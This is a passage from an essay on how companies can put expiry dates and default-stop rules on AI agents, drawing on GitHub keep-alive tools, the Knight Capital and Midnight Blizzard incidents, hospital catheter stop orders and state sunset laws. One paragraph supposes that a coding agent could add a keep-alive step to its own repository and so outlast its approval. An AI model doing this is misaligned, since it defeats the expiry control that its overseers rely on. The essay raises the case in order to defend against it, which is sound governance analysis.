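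Other programmers have packaged the same idea for general use. npm's *Keepalive Workflow* describes a tool that by default adds a dummy change, or calls GitHub's interface instead, once the last change is 50 days old. If a person last edited the code on January 1, the first dummy change would come around February 20, ten days before the limit, and another around April 11. The schedule can then run "indefinitely". Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub Workflow Immortality* describes a smaller project that forcibly turns disabled workflows back on.

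Maintainers have a legitimate reason to use these tools, because GitHub's rule would otherwise stop jobs they want. But the tools also keep jobs running after maintainers lose interest in them. This makes the rule useless in those repositories, because a dummy change looks like human activity. The rule stopped too many useful jobs, which gave maintainers a reason to automate the activity that was supposed to show their interest. A fixed deadline is harder to extend by accident. GitHub now offers one for scheduled agents, and rebuilding the workflow does not change the deadline unless someone explicitly asks for that.

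### Losses from old code and old accounts

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a function it no longer used started running again. The function, Power Peg, was part of the software that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but did not delete or deactivate it, according to jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*. A particular flag, or software switch, could still start it.

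The US market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight broke the unused function in 2005 when it moved a section of code. In late July 2012, the firm incorrectly installed new code in the same system. When the market opened on August 1, some customers' orders triggered the old function, which could no longer recognize when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes, the system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

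Deleting Power Peg would probably have prevented this accident, but the SEC also blamed poor testing and the lack of a control that compared outgoing orders with those the system had received. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay by a web operations engineer, warns against reading the SEC's order as a post-mortem, an engineering account of how an accident happened.

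Google's method might well have missed Power Peg, because Sensenmann's logs record when a whole program runs, and Knight's order system was in regular use. Checking whether the code was reachable would not have helped either, because the flag could still lead to the old function. Similarly, an agent that works every day can keep a payment tool that it hasn't used for a year. To find such leftovers, a reviewer has to check the use of each tool and permission separately. Some software teams give every flag an expiry date when they create it, so that someone has to consider removing the flag and the code behind it.

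In November 2023, Russian state-backed attackers got into an old test account at Microsoft, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft*. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), named after the group, says the attackers tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid detection. The test account did not require a second proof of identity. From there, they found and took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems.

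The attackers then created their own applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to mailboxes. By the time Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024, the attackers had read email from what the company called "a very small percentage" of its corporate accounts, including some senior leaders' accounts. Microsoft doesn't say whether the account and the old application had owners or whether anyone still used them. It advises other organizations to look closely at privileges held by identities that are unknown or no longer in use.

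Microsoft also says that if the same team set up the test environment today, company policy would require the second proof of identity. The old account had kept its original, weaker protection. An expiry date could have forced someone to bring the account up to the new standard or close it. Once the attackers had created their own applications, closing the account might no longer have been enough, since such applications can keep their access after an attacker loses the original login.

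### What carries over to agents

Leases also work well for AI agents where the systems that an agent uses refuse expired tokens. Suppose the invoice agent gets a 24-hour token at two o'clock on Tuesday morning, and the company stops issuing new ones at noon. The agent can use its last token for at most another 14 hours, even if nobody finds all its triggers. That limit covers only what the token controls. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that the agent may already have used a token to get another one or to start a job that will never check the original token again.

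The agent also must not be able to renew its own lease. A person had to write and install the GitHub keep-alive tools, but a coding agent with permission to edit its repository could add the same step itself. It would not need a desire to survive to do this. If it were told to keep a nightly report working and found that GitHub had disabled the schedule, adding a keep-alive step would be an obvious repair. Companies should therefore leave renewal to an account that the agent cannot use.

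Google's treatment of tests offers a way to judge whether an agent is needed. OpenClaw's check-ins every 30 minutes resemble automated test runs, because they happen whether or not anyone benefits. Ash and Flux, the agents that answered each other for at least nine days, would have seemed busy if messages from another agent counted as use. A reviewer could treat them as one unit, as Google does with a library and its test, and ask whether any person or necessary system used what they produced. For the invoice agent, the number of its payments that colleagues released is a better measure than the number of nightly runs. Released payments would have fallen to zero after the new software arrived in May, while the nightly runs continued.

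Engineers' ability to trace what started what is much harder to carry over to AI agents. Linux keeps track of every process on a machine, and Google's build system records how its code fits together. But an agent can create a schedule with one vendor, a webhook with another and a sub-agent with a third, and none of those vendors necessarily keeps a record of all three.

Even on a single machine, the remedies for orphans can fail to stop a trigger. If an agent adds a nightly job to a Linux server's scheduler, the scheduler starts the job and becomes its parent. The job is not an orphan in the Unix sense, so it gets no signal when the agent ends. A company could instead require every trigger an agent creates to have the same expiry date as the agent. If the invoice agent's permission ended on March 31, a reminder job it set up in January would end the same day, unless a person decided to keep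 it.

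## Whether an agent should stop or continue when nobody decides

The invoice agent's owner may not have renewed or retired it by March 31. She may have changed departments, missed the email or put off the decision until after the month-end close. The company therefore needs a default, a rule for what happens to the agent when nobody decides.

### Four arrangements

A company can approve the agent under any of four arrangements.

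| Arrangement | What the company sets up | If nobody decides by March 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No date | An approval with no end | The agent keeps running |
| Review without expiry | A review due by March 31 | The agent keeps running, and the review is overdue |
| Expiry with automatic renewal | Permission until March 31, which the system then extends | The agent keeps running under a new date |
| Expiry unless reauthorized | Permission until March 31, which only an accountable person can extend after a review | The agent stops |

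When nobody decides, the agent stops only if its authorization was set to expire without reauthorization. Under the other arrangements it keeps queuing payments, but the records differ. An auditor can see an overdue review, whereas automatic renewal hides the same neglect because the registry shows a current approval with a future date. Automatic renewal can be worse than having no date, since anyone who checks the registry might assume that a person considered the agent last March.

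Lawmakers face the same choice. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in their default rule. A permanent law continues until the legislature repeals it, and a temporary one ends unless the legislature renews it. The default matters because passing any bill takes time, votes and attention. Without those constraints, lawmakers would keep the laws they wanted and drop the others, and the default would make little difference.

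Gersen distinguishes the effort of enacting a law from the effort of maintaining it afterwards, for example by fighting off attempts to repeal it. A temporary law moves some of the effort of enactment to the expiry date. It doesn't necessarily take more effort overall, because it may be easier to pass at first and need less defending in the meantime. The same could be true of agents, but renewing them still takes time. If each yearly reauthorization takes an hour, a company with 300 agents spends nearly eight weeks of one person's working time on renewals every year.

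Whether that is justified depends on how likely the first decision was to be right. Gersen concludes that temporary laws have certain advantages where the initial judgment is likely to be wrong, and permanent laws where it is likely to be right. A manager who approves an agent usually judges it from a demonstration, before it has been tried on most of the cases it will handle. That judgment is probably less reliable than it would be for a payroll script that does the same calculation every month.

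An end date also forces people to reconsider whether to continue. Alexander Hamilton used this argument in 1787 to defend the US Constitution's two-year limit on military funding. He argued that legislators would have to reconsider the army at least every two years and vote on it in front of their constituents, and that the opposition could then warn the public. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously correct, since lawmakers may examine a temporary measure less closely each time it comes up for renewal.

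### The argument for stopping by default

The case for expiry unless reauthorized rests on four premises:

1. People often fail to act, even when an agent is no longer needed.
2. Letting an unneeded agent run costs more than stopping a needed one by mistake.
3. Someone will renew the agents that are needed.
4. When permission expires, the agent really does stop.

The last premise depends on engineering, because an expiry date has no effect if other systems still accept the agent's credentials. The others depend on how people behave and what the agent does.

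There is good evidence that people often fail to act. Many of the enabled agents in Arrakis's data had been idle for months, although somebody could presumably have switched them off. People also fail to act when the stakes are more obvious. Over a third of attending physicians are unaware that their own hospital patients have urinary catheters, according to *Written reminders can reduce the length of time patients have urinary catheters*.

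An owner's silence doesn't show whether she is happy with an agent or has forgotten it, but automatic renewal counts it as agreement either way. Silence may often mean satisfaction, since people rarely write to the IT department to report that something works, and the colleagues who release the invoice agent's payments every morning may be glad to have it. If the company warns the owner that the agent will stop unless she replies, her silence becomes more informative, because an owner who wants the agent now has a reason to answer.

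The premise that a forgotten agent does more harm than a mistaken stop is harder to defend. Most forgotten agents probably do little damage, while stopping the invoice agent could delay payments to dozens of suppliers. The usual reply is that people notice a mistaken stop quickly and can reverse it, whereas a forgotten agent's danger can go unnoticed for years, as it did with Knight Capital's unused function. This reply is weaker for agents that run rarely, because if an agent that prepares a tax filing stops in April, nobody may notice until the company has missed the July deadline.

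The argument doesn't actually require a mistaken stop to be the cheaper error in every case. It depends on the agents that nobody has renewed, and on how many of those the company still needs. Let q be the share of them that are still needed, S the average cost of stopping a needed agent, and C the average cost of letting an unneeded one run. Stopping by default is cheaper if

q × S < (1 − q) × C

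Suppose a company has 100 agents and needs 70 of them. Owners renew 63 of the needed agents and, out of habit, 9 of the 30 unneeded ones. Nobody has decided about the other 28, of which 7 are needed and 21 are not, so q, the share of undecided agents that are needed, is 0.25. Stopping all 28 costs less than continuing them all as long as a mistaken stop costs less than three times as much as a needless continuation.

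If owners are less attentive and renew only 35 of the 70 needed agents, the default applies to the other 35 and to 21 unneeded ones. Stopping is then the better default only if a mistaken stop does less than 0.6 times as much harm as a needless continuation. Even if each mistake does the same harm in both companies, the better default can differ because owners respond more reliably in one than in the other. A company can therefore strengthen the case for expiry by making renewal easy for people who want it.

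### What happened when hospitals made removal the default

Hospitals have tested defaults on a similar problem. Staff often leave a urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder, in place after the patient stops needing it. Removal usually takes four steps, according to AHRQ's *Reducing Unnecessary Urinary Catheter Use* (2013), a review from the US government's healthcare research agency. A physician has to notice the catheter, recognize that the patient no longer needs it and write an order, and then a nurse has to take it out. If anyone misses a step, the catheter stays in, and each extra day increases the risk of infection and other complications.

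A reminder, such as a sticker on the patient's chart, prompts staff to consider removing the catheter, but it stays in if they ignore the reminder. A stop order makes removal the default after a set time or when a stated condition occurs, unless the patient still needs the catheter. A reminder is like reviewing an agent that has no expiry, and a stop order is like having an agent expire unless someone reauthorizes it.

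At three hospitals in Ontario, researchers randomly assigned 692 patients who had recently received urinary catheters either to usual care or to stop orders, which were prewritten orders to remove the catheter if the patient no longer met specified criteria. The stop orders reduced inappropriate catheter use by 1.69 days per patient (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.15) and total use by 1.34 days (0.64 to 2.05). The trial did not establish that they also prevented urinary tract infections, the harm that made inappropriate use a concern. Infections developed in 19.0% of patients with stop orders and 20.2% of those under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

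After staff removed their first catheter, 8.6% of patients with stop orders and 7.0% of the others needed a new one. The difference could again be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the risk (the confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.72 to 2.11).

Meddings, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis*, combined the results of 14 studies of reminders and stop orders. Together, the two methods reduced infections per 1,000 days of catheter use by 52% and shortened use by an average of 2.61 days, or 37%. With later studies included, the reduction in infections was 53% across 11 studies, though hospitals in five of those studies were also trying to insert fewer catheters.

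These results don't show whether stop orders or reminders work better, although people sometimes take them to favor stop orders. Meddings and colleagues measured the effects in standard deviations, which allows comparison between studies that report their results differently. Stop orders shortened catheter use by 0.30 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.001). The estimated reduction from reminders was larger, at 1.54 standard deviations, but too uncertain to exclude no effect (p = 0.071). To find out which works better, researchers would need to assign similar patients to one or the other.

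A later trial suggests that a reminder alone can fail. In *Reducing urinary catheter use using an electronic reminder system in hospitalized patients*, Mitchell, Northcote and colleagues (2019) attached a small flashing light to the catheter bags in ten wards of an Australian hospital. The light turned from green to red after 24 hours, and nurses could not alter it. Wards began using the lights at different times, in random order. Among 1,167 patients, the lights had no clear effect on how soon staff removed catheters (hazard ratio 1.02, where above 1 means earlier removal). Outside intensive care, the average duration fell by 23%, from 5.00 to 3.84 days. The team gave a reason for analyzing these patients separately, but they are still a subgroup in a single hospital.

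Larger improvements have come from programs that made several changes. *Reducing indwelling urinary catheter use* (Youngerman, Salmasian and colleagues, 2018) followed a medical center that introduced staff training, then electronic tracking, then an alert, and then a new order form on which orders expired automatically. Between the first phase and the last, days of catheter use fell by 28% and infections by 82%, relative to days patients spent in the hospital. The rate of reinsertion also fell slightly, from 3.66% to 3.25%. Because infections fell much more than catheter use, shorter use is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The form also made physicians consider alternatives and give a reason for each catheter, so the study cannot isolate the effect of expiry.

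A much larger trial, *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections* (2021), randomly assigned patients either to catheter orders that expired after 48 hours unless someone acted or to orders that did not expire, according to its registration. It enrolled 79,369 participants at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals and ended on April 4, 2023, according to BiotechHunter's listing. The registration gives no results.

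The hospital group introduced expiry for all such orders the next day, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *Executing Strategic Change*. At its Columbia campus, the ratio of actual to predicted catheter infections barely fell, from 1.05 in 2022 to 1.03 in the first ten months of 2023, against a target of 0.69. However, the universal rule applied for only seven of those ten months, and some orders had already been expiring during the trial.

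There is especially little evidence on whether removing catheters too early harms patients. Only four of the 14 studies in the 2010 analysis reported how often patients needed another catheter, and those rates were low and similar with and without the intervention. AHRQ found no data on harm from early removal in 12 later studies.

The comparison with agents has limits. A nurse sees the patient every day, can often judge whether a catheter is needed, and will soon find out if removing it was a mistake, whereas someone who reviews an agent may not know which colleagues depend on it. The hospital evidence therefore supports the claim that changing the default can end unneeded use sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about how often a company would stop an agent it needs.

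### When something needed expires

The case for expiry assumes that people often fail to act, but also that someone will renew the agents that are needed. These assumptions conflict, because an owner who ignores requests to retire an agent may also ignore requests to renew one. People may be more likely to act when they are about to lose something useful, but laws and regulations have lapsed even when most of the people responsible wanted to keep them.

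Idaho's administrative rules expire every year unless the legislature extends them. In 2019, the two chambers disagreed about their powers to review rules and adjourned without passing the usual extension. More than 8,000 pages of rules were due to end on July 1, although nobody had decided to end them. The governor reissued most of them as temporary rules and dropped others. This worked because one official could restore almost everything quickly, but such a large batch leaves little time to consider each rule. A company that sets the same expiry date for every agent creates the same problem, so it should spread the dates over the year.

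The federal program that regulated security at high-risk chemical plants lapsed on July 28, 2023. The House had voted overwhelmingly to extend it, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. Inspectors lost their authority to enforce the security standards, but the plants still held dangerous chemicals.

Another example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, as a dispute over government funding led to a shutdown. Congress restored the law in November, but only until January 30, 2026, so companies had to prepare for another possible lapse within weeks.

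Sometimes it is unclear whether a lapse is a mistake. The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994, expired after ten years despite proposals to make it permanent. Supporters could see this as a failure to act, while opponents could say the law had expired as intended. Companies can avoid this ambiguity by recording whether an agent stopped because its owner declined to renew it or never replied. Frequent stops without a reply suggest that the notices are not reaching the right people.

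### Bargaining at the deadline

An end date changes who can get their way by doing nothing. In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry supported an end date for a law on import duties, arguing that without one, the president or a single house could block its repeal. But an end date lets the same president or house block the law's renewal. Opponents then don't need enough votes to repeal the law. They only have to delay, and they can ask for something in return for their cooperation.

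Bargaining over renewal can produce more short deadlines. In late 2005, Congress could not agree on renewing the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and security law passed after the September 11 attacks, so it briefly extended the expiring provisions. It renewed most of them in March 2006.

Gersen's analysis suggests why some lawmakers may like to keep a law temporary. Suppose a law is worth v a year to an industry, which values each later year at a fraction δ of the one before. If the law is permanent and nobody will repeal it, its present value is

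v / (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.9, that comes to 10v. A five-year law with no chance of renewal is worth only about 4.1v. The industry should therefore offer less for the temporary law, but it has a reason to make another offer when the law is about to expire. Gersen notes that a series of short deals may bring lawmakers more in total than one long deal.

The same can happen in a company. Suppose the head of security has to sign the invoice agent's renewal, and the accounts department cannot close the month without the agent. She might reasonably insist that the agent go back to asking for confirmation before each payment. She could also demand the department's support in an unrelated budget dispute. The accounts department has leverage too, because it can submit the request on March 30, when refusing would leave suppliers unpaid. In general, the side that would suffer less from a lapse has the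 stronger bargaining position.

A company can reduce this leverage by requiring renewal requests a month early and allowing only conditions that concern the agent itself. If the two sides still disagree on March 31, someone senior to both should decide. Repeated short extensions would only give them new deadlines to bargain over.

### Whether an end date makes the first approval easier

An end date can also affect whether an agent is approved at all. A cautious manager might approve one for a year but not indefinitely. Supporters of sunset provisions, which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, have long argued that they make compromise easier because opponents know they will get a second chance to oppose the law.

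In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested this with 1,639 adults in the United States. Each participant read a proposed law about either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The researchers randomly varied whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral. They also varied whether it had no end date, a fixed end date, or an end that depended on an evaluation.

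Sunset clauses did not increase support overall. Liberals became more willing to support conservative laws that had either kind of sunset clause, but conservatives did not become more willing to support liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises. Sunset clauses also gave liberals more faith that a future Congress would change a conservative law if it proved ineffective.

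The explanation is uncertain. Underhill and Ayres suggest that liberals may have cared more about the goals of these particular laws or about evidence that a law works, but they came up with these explanations after seeing the results. They ran the survey in fall 2019, and politics at the time may have affected the answers. The participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, and unlike managers, they would not have to live with the consequences.

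The experiment gives no reason to expect that an end date will generally make colleagues more willing to approve an agent. The liberals' response is still a useful warning, because an approver who is reassured by an end date is relying on a future review that may be superficial or may never happen. He could ask whether he would approve the agent if he knew it would still be running in five years. If he wouldn't, he should approve it only if the company has tested that it will stop on the end date.

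End dates can make costs look smaller too. The US tax law of 2017 was projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, partly because 23 sections that lowered individual income taxes would expire in December 2025. Without the expiry dates, the projection was $2.2 trillion. Critics said the dates hid the true cost because lawmakers would probably extend the cuts. Congress made most of them permanent in July 2025. A team that proposes a one-year trial of an agent may likewise leave out the cost of later years. By the end of the trial, colleagues may rely on the agent and have forgotten how to do the work themselves, which makes it harder to refuse renewal than it seemed at the start.

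### Softer forms of expiry

A company can reduce the damage from mistaken stops while keeping expiry dates. The US Bankruptcy Act of 1800 had two safeguards of this kind. It was to last for five years and then until the end of the next session of Congress, so lawmakers would have another chance to act before it ended, and its expiry would not interrupt bankruptcy cases that had already begun. Congress repealed the law after three years, and an agent's expiry date should likewise never stop anyone from retiring it early.

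The simplest protection is to notify people. NewYork-Presbyterian's system alerts nurses when a catheter order is about to expire and again when it has expired. It also alerts them when an order has no matching catheter record, or the reverse. A company could similarly look for agents that run without a valid approval. Notifying only the owner would fail for an orphaned agent, so the company should also warn the owner's manager and the people who use the agent's output. For the invoice agent, those users are the colleagues who release its payments.

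A grace period gives people who were away or did not understand the notice time to respond. It should cover at least one time when someone would miss the agent. Two weeks is plenty for an agent that runs every night, but an agent that runs once a quarter may need more than three months. The company should allow only one grace period for each expiry, because repeated grace periods would amount to automatic renewal.

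During the grace period, the company can reduce the agent's permissions. Suppose it sends notice about the invoice agent on March 1 and gets no reply. On March 31, it removes the agent's permission to queue payments, but the agent still matches invoices and lists them for a colleague to enter by hand. Anyone who depends on the agent will probably notice the next morning, when the queue is empty. If nobody has renewed the agent by April 14, the company stops it and revokes its credentials, but keeps its instructions for another 90 days in case somebody needs them.

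This order removes the most dangerous permission first and gives people a reason to respond while the agent is still easy to restore. But a partly restricted agent could mark invoices as handled when it can no longer queue the payments, leaving suppliers unpaid while the records look correct. The company should test the restricted version before the expiry date. An agent that can only read data can still leak it, so the company should revoke all access at once if it suspects that an outsider controls the agent.

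Some agents should continue by default because stopping them would endanger people. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to monitor the pressure in its oxygen supply and call an engineer when it drops. If the agent's permission ran out at midnight, there might be nobody watching the pressure. A mistaken stop could do so much harm that the agent should continue by default even if the hospital probably no longer needs it.

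The hospital can still avoid treating silence as approval. When the date passes, it could keep the monitoring and the calls to the engineer, remove any permissions these don't require, and block changes to the agent. It could also notify a more senior person each day until someone decides. Unlike automatic renewal, this makes it clear that nobody has decided.

Many owners will believe their agent is too important to stop, so a company needs a way to check. NewYork-Presbyterian accepts a catheter order for comfort care only if the patient also has an active comfort-care order, and a catheter order from the urology department must name the urologist who approved it. A company could similarly require someone other than the owner to confirm in writing that stopping the agent would endanger people. That person should also say who or what would take over if the agent failed, since it could fail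 at any time.

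## Whether sunset laws remove what is no longer needed

Many US states passed general sunset laws in the late 1970s, and some have operated them ever since. These laws put a whole class of agencies or rules on a schedule of review and expiry. Lawmakers can also attach a sunset provision to a single law, as Congress did with the assault weapons ban, but a general sunset law is closer to a company policy that gives hundreds of agents expiry dates.

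Supporters hoped sunset laws would remove whatever had outlived its purpose. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* gives an extreme example of what can happen without them. From 1264, the University of Oxford made candidates for a master's degree swear never to be reconciled with a man named Henry Symeonis. It dropped the oath in 1827, by which time he had been dead for centuries and nobody knew what he had done. The university had considered dropping it in 1651 but kept it without giving a clear reason, so even a scheduled review might not have helped.

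### How Texas reviews its agencies

Texas has had a general sunset law since 1977. Each agency has a date on which it ends unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 entities are on the schedule, and an average of 22 come up every two years. The current cycle runs as follows:

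1. In September 2025, the commission published reports in which the agencies due for review described their own work, performance and problems.
2. The commission's staff study each agency, hear in confidence from people who deal with it, and publish recommendations.
3. The commission, which consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and later votes on what to recommend.
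4. Between January and June 2027, the legislature considers a bill for each agency. It can change or drop the commission's recommendations.
5. If the bill passes, the agency continues, usually with changes. If it fails, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

The staff first ask whether Texas still needs the agency. They also ask whether it duplicates another agency's work and, under a more recent criterion, how it oversees any AI systems it uses. A company could divide the work the same way. The invoice agent's owner would write the first account, someone outside her department would check it with the colleagues who release the payments, and a third person would decide.

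The company couldn't match the depth of Texas's reviews. A staff review there typically took three to eight months, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2012), an earlier edition of the guide. Texas can spend that long on each one because it reviews only about 11 agencies a year.

Some public bodies don't expire under sunset laws. Texas reviews its river authorities and the agencies created by its constitution, but they are not automatically abolished on a sunset date. Most courts and universities are exempt from the process.

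Even when an agency is subject to expiry, it doesn't always end if its bill fails. In 2009, the bills for six entities failed, including the state's transportation and insurance departments, and the legislature extended all six for two more years. In 2011, the governor vetoed the bills for two agencies, and lawmakers extended those agencies as well.

The Texas Residential Construction Commission, which regulated home builders, was not rescued in this way. The sunset staff recommended abolishing it in 2009, but the Sunset Commission voted to keep it with changes. The legislature considered stronger regulation of builders but chose not to pass the bill, and the agency ended that September. Expiry was therefore a much weaker threat to the department that ran the state's highways than to an agency Texas could do without.

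### What Texas abolished

The 2012 guide lists what happened in each legislative session from 1979 to 2011. The table groups those sessions and leaves out agencies that the process could not abolish.

| Sessions | Agencies reviewed | Abolished outright | Abolished, with functions moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 26 | 7 (27%) | 6 (23%) |
| 1981 to 1985 | 90 | 12 (13%) | 3 (3%) |
| 1987 to 2011 | 301 | 18 (6%) | 32 (11%) |

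Half of the agencies in the first round were abolished or merged into others. Outright abolition then became much rarer, although Texas went on merging agencies. This decline in abolitions has probably continued since 2011. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives totals of 603 reviews and 42 outright abolitions since 1977. If the commission has counted the same way throughout, about 150 of those reviews but only five of the abolitions came after 2011.

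The simplest explanation for the decline in closures is that Texas had accumulated agencies it didn't need and closed most of them after the first reviews. But the early reviews also concentrated on whether the state should regulate certain occupations at all, and a small licensing board is easier to close than a department of insurance. Some of the decline may come from this change in what Texas was reviewing. Agencies may also have improved because they expected a review, in which case fewer closures would be a sign of success. The counts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

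They also overstate how much activity stopped. In 2025, the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill. It then moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department, so Texans can still buy tickets. A company could similarly retire the invoice agent and give its payment permissions to another agent, which would remove one entry from its registry but leave the same access in use.

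In 2012, the commission estimated that the process returned $29 for every dollar spent on it. Its current estimate is $17. The two calculations start in different years, so the fall is only a rough sign of diminishing returns. Both depend largely on forecasts of how much changes in the law will save, and the commission has an interest in reporting a high number.

### Why many states gave up

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981*, described Colorado's first five years as trial and error, with some mistakes, but found that the process eventually became cost-effective.

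Other states were less satisfied. Of the 45 states that replied to a 2001 survey, 32 had tried a sunset process and half of those had dropped it, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). South Carolina ended its program in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost much more than the state gained by eliminating programs.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) gives a much lower count of repeals, citing a 2010 list on which only five states had repealed their sunset laws and three had never had one. The two counts may differ because some states kept their law but stopped using it, or replaced it with a weaker process. Rhode Island's program, for example, is listed as inactive.

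Baugus and Bose hypothesize that states may lose interest because the first cycles deal with the most pressing problems and later ones find less to fix. This fits the Texas figures and South Carolina's complaint, but a state might also give up because its reviews were poor from the start. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis on the economics of end dates, concludes that legislatures rubber-stamped most early sunset legislation when it came up for renewal.

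Baugus and Bose collected 505 later reviews from 11 states, most conducted between 2005 and 2014, and found that 104 (21%) ended with the body under review being eliminated. Ohio, which reviews far more small boards and temporary committees than other states do, accounts for 79 of the 104. Without Ohio, the share falls to 11%. Four of the 11 states eliminated nothing, though three of those had reviewed no more than 12 bodies.

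Ohio's total suggests that the number of agents closed is a poor measure of a cleanup. A company could close 79 abandoned test agents in a month and report that it had removed a quarter of its agents. If none of the 79 had working credentials, the company would have a tidier registry but face almost the same risk as before. A better measure would be the number of permissions and credentials that the review removed.

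Twelve states also hold what Baugus and Bose call sunrise reviews, which require anyone proposing a new regulatory board to justify it first, for instance by comparing its costs and benefits. They note that nobody has yet established how well these reviews work. The idea suits agents because employees can create one in an afternoon, and rejecting a proposed agent avoids having to retire it later.

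### Ending agencies and ending rules

Most of the early laws put end dates on agencies. A few states put them on rules instead, so an agency can continue while its individual rules expire. Tennessee's agencies face sunset reviews, and its administrative rules also expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*.

A company can likewise set one end date for a whole agent or separate dates for its permissions. When the invoice agent's end date arrives, someone has to consider whether the company still needs the agent. It may well, and the reviewer could then renew the agent without noticing that it has been queuing payments under $500 on its own since June. If that permission had its own end date, someone would have to review it too. More dates mean more work, so a company might set separate ones only for permissions to spend money,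 delete data or contact people outside the company.

### Whether sunset laws made states richer

Quandt and Jones (2026) make the boldest claim for sunset laws in *An Iridescent Sunset*, the data release for their 2025 article. They write that earlier studies had not found that sunset laws made government more efficient or reduced waste. Those studies could show only correlations, so Quandt and Jones tried to isolate the laws' effect on each state's economic output, using annual data from 1963 onward.

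They used two methods. The first, staggered difference-in-differences, compares changes in output over the same years between states that had adopted a law and states that had not, allowing for different adoption dates. The second, synthetic control, compares one adopting state with a weighted average of other states that matches it before the law took effect. Any later gap between them can serve as an estimate of the law's effect.

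In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adopting a sunset law was associated with a rise of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, in output per person within ten years. The gains tapered off after about five years. They were meaningfully smaller when he and Jones excluded states without a good match, and some groups of adopting states had negative estimates. The abstract of the data release gives a headline figure of $14,000, or 59.8%. The Cicero Institute, where Quandt is chief economist, reports a range of roughly 27% to 60%.

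Even the lower figure is hard to believe. A gain of 27% over ten years means about 2.4% of extra growth every year, which would more than double the usual US rate of around 2% per person. In a state of 30 million people, about the population of Texas, $9,000 a person comes to $270 billion a year. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which has good reason to publicize its achievements, claims $1.1 billion in savings and revenue since 1985. Lighter regulation could raise output in ways the commission's figures don't count, but the effect would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

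The comparison itself may be flawed, because difference-in-differences assumes that adopting states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others. Since 36 states had some kind of sunset law by 1982, few were left for comparison, though the exact number depends on how Quandt and Jones classified the laws. If adopters happened to benefit more from the economic changes of the late 1970s and 1980s, the estimated effect of sunset laws would include growth that had other causes.

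The synthetic controls produced a more modest result. Tennessee was the only state with a robust effect, a gain of about $3,000 per person after it adopted expiring rules in 1991. According to the Cicero Institute, that gain lasted to the end of the data. New Hampshire and Utah had positive but inconclusive results, and Idaho's change was too recent to evaluate fully. Tennessee's strict rule may explain why it did better, but so could something else that happened there, since only one of the four states had a clear gain.

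Quandt's employer and the Archbridge Institute both promote sunset laws, and his summary recommends stricter ones. This is a reason to give the study's checks more weight than its headline result, but not to dismiss the study, since the summary openly reports the smaller and negative estimates. Quandt and Jones also interpret the results more cautiously than the numbers alone would suggest. They think sunset laws produce a one-time gain by clearing out low-value agencies and rules, with no permanent increase in growth.

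### Effects on regulation and spending

Sunset laws should affect the number of rules before they affect the economy. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, Sobel and Dove compared how the fifty states review their rules and found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the overall amount of regulation. Requirements to estimate a new rule's effect on the state budget and to present cheaper alternatives also seemed to help somewhat. They found only limited evidence that review by the legislature or an independent agency reduced new regulation.

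This result is more believable than a 27% rise in output, because expiry acts directly on the rules that Sobel and Dove measured. It may still be partly due to states hostile to regulation being more likely to adopt sunset laws. We also can't tell from the amount of regulation whether the rules that disappeared were the unneeded ones, just as a company could end up with fewer agents by expiring them at random.

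The evidence on spending is less clear. Waller's dissertation, *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (2009), found that states with sunset programs spent less and provided more services. This main finding comes from an attempt to isolate the effect of the laws. Baugus and Bose quote a passage from the dissertation that simply compares averages, where the difference in spending was small and not statistically significant. The favorable result therefore depends on how well Waller adjusted for other differences between the states.

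Waller attributes the improvement to legislators' supervision of officials, and he found the strongest association in states that review all their statutory agencies. If he is right, sunset reviews can have lasting benefits even after the obvious candidates for closure are gone. His dissertation is the best evidence here against the view that the benefits come only from clearing a backlog, but it is a single study and its result changes with the method. The case for an initial cleanup is stronger because the Texas closures, the fading gains in Quandt and Jones's estimates and the states' loss of interest all support it.

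### Why legislators keep a process that abolishes little

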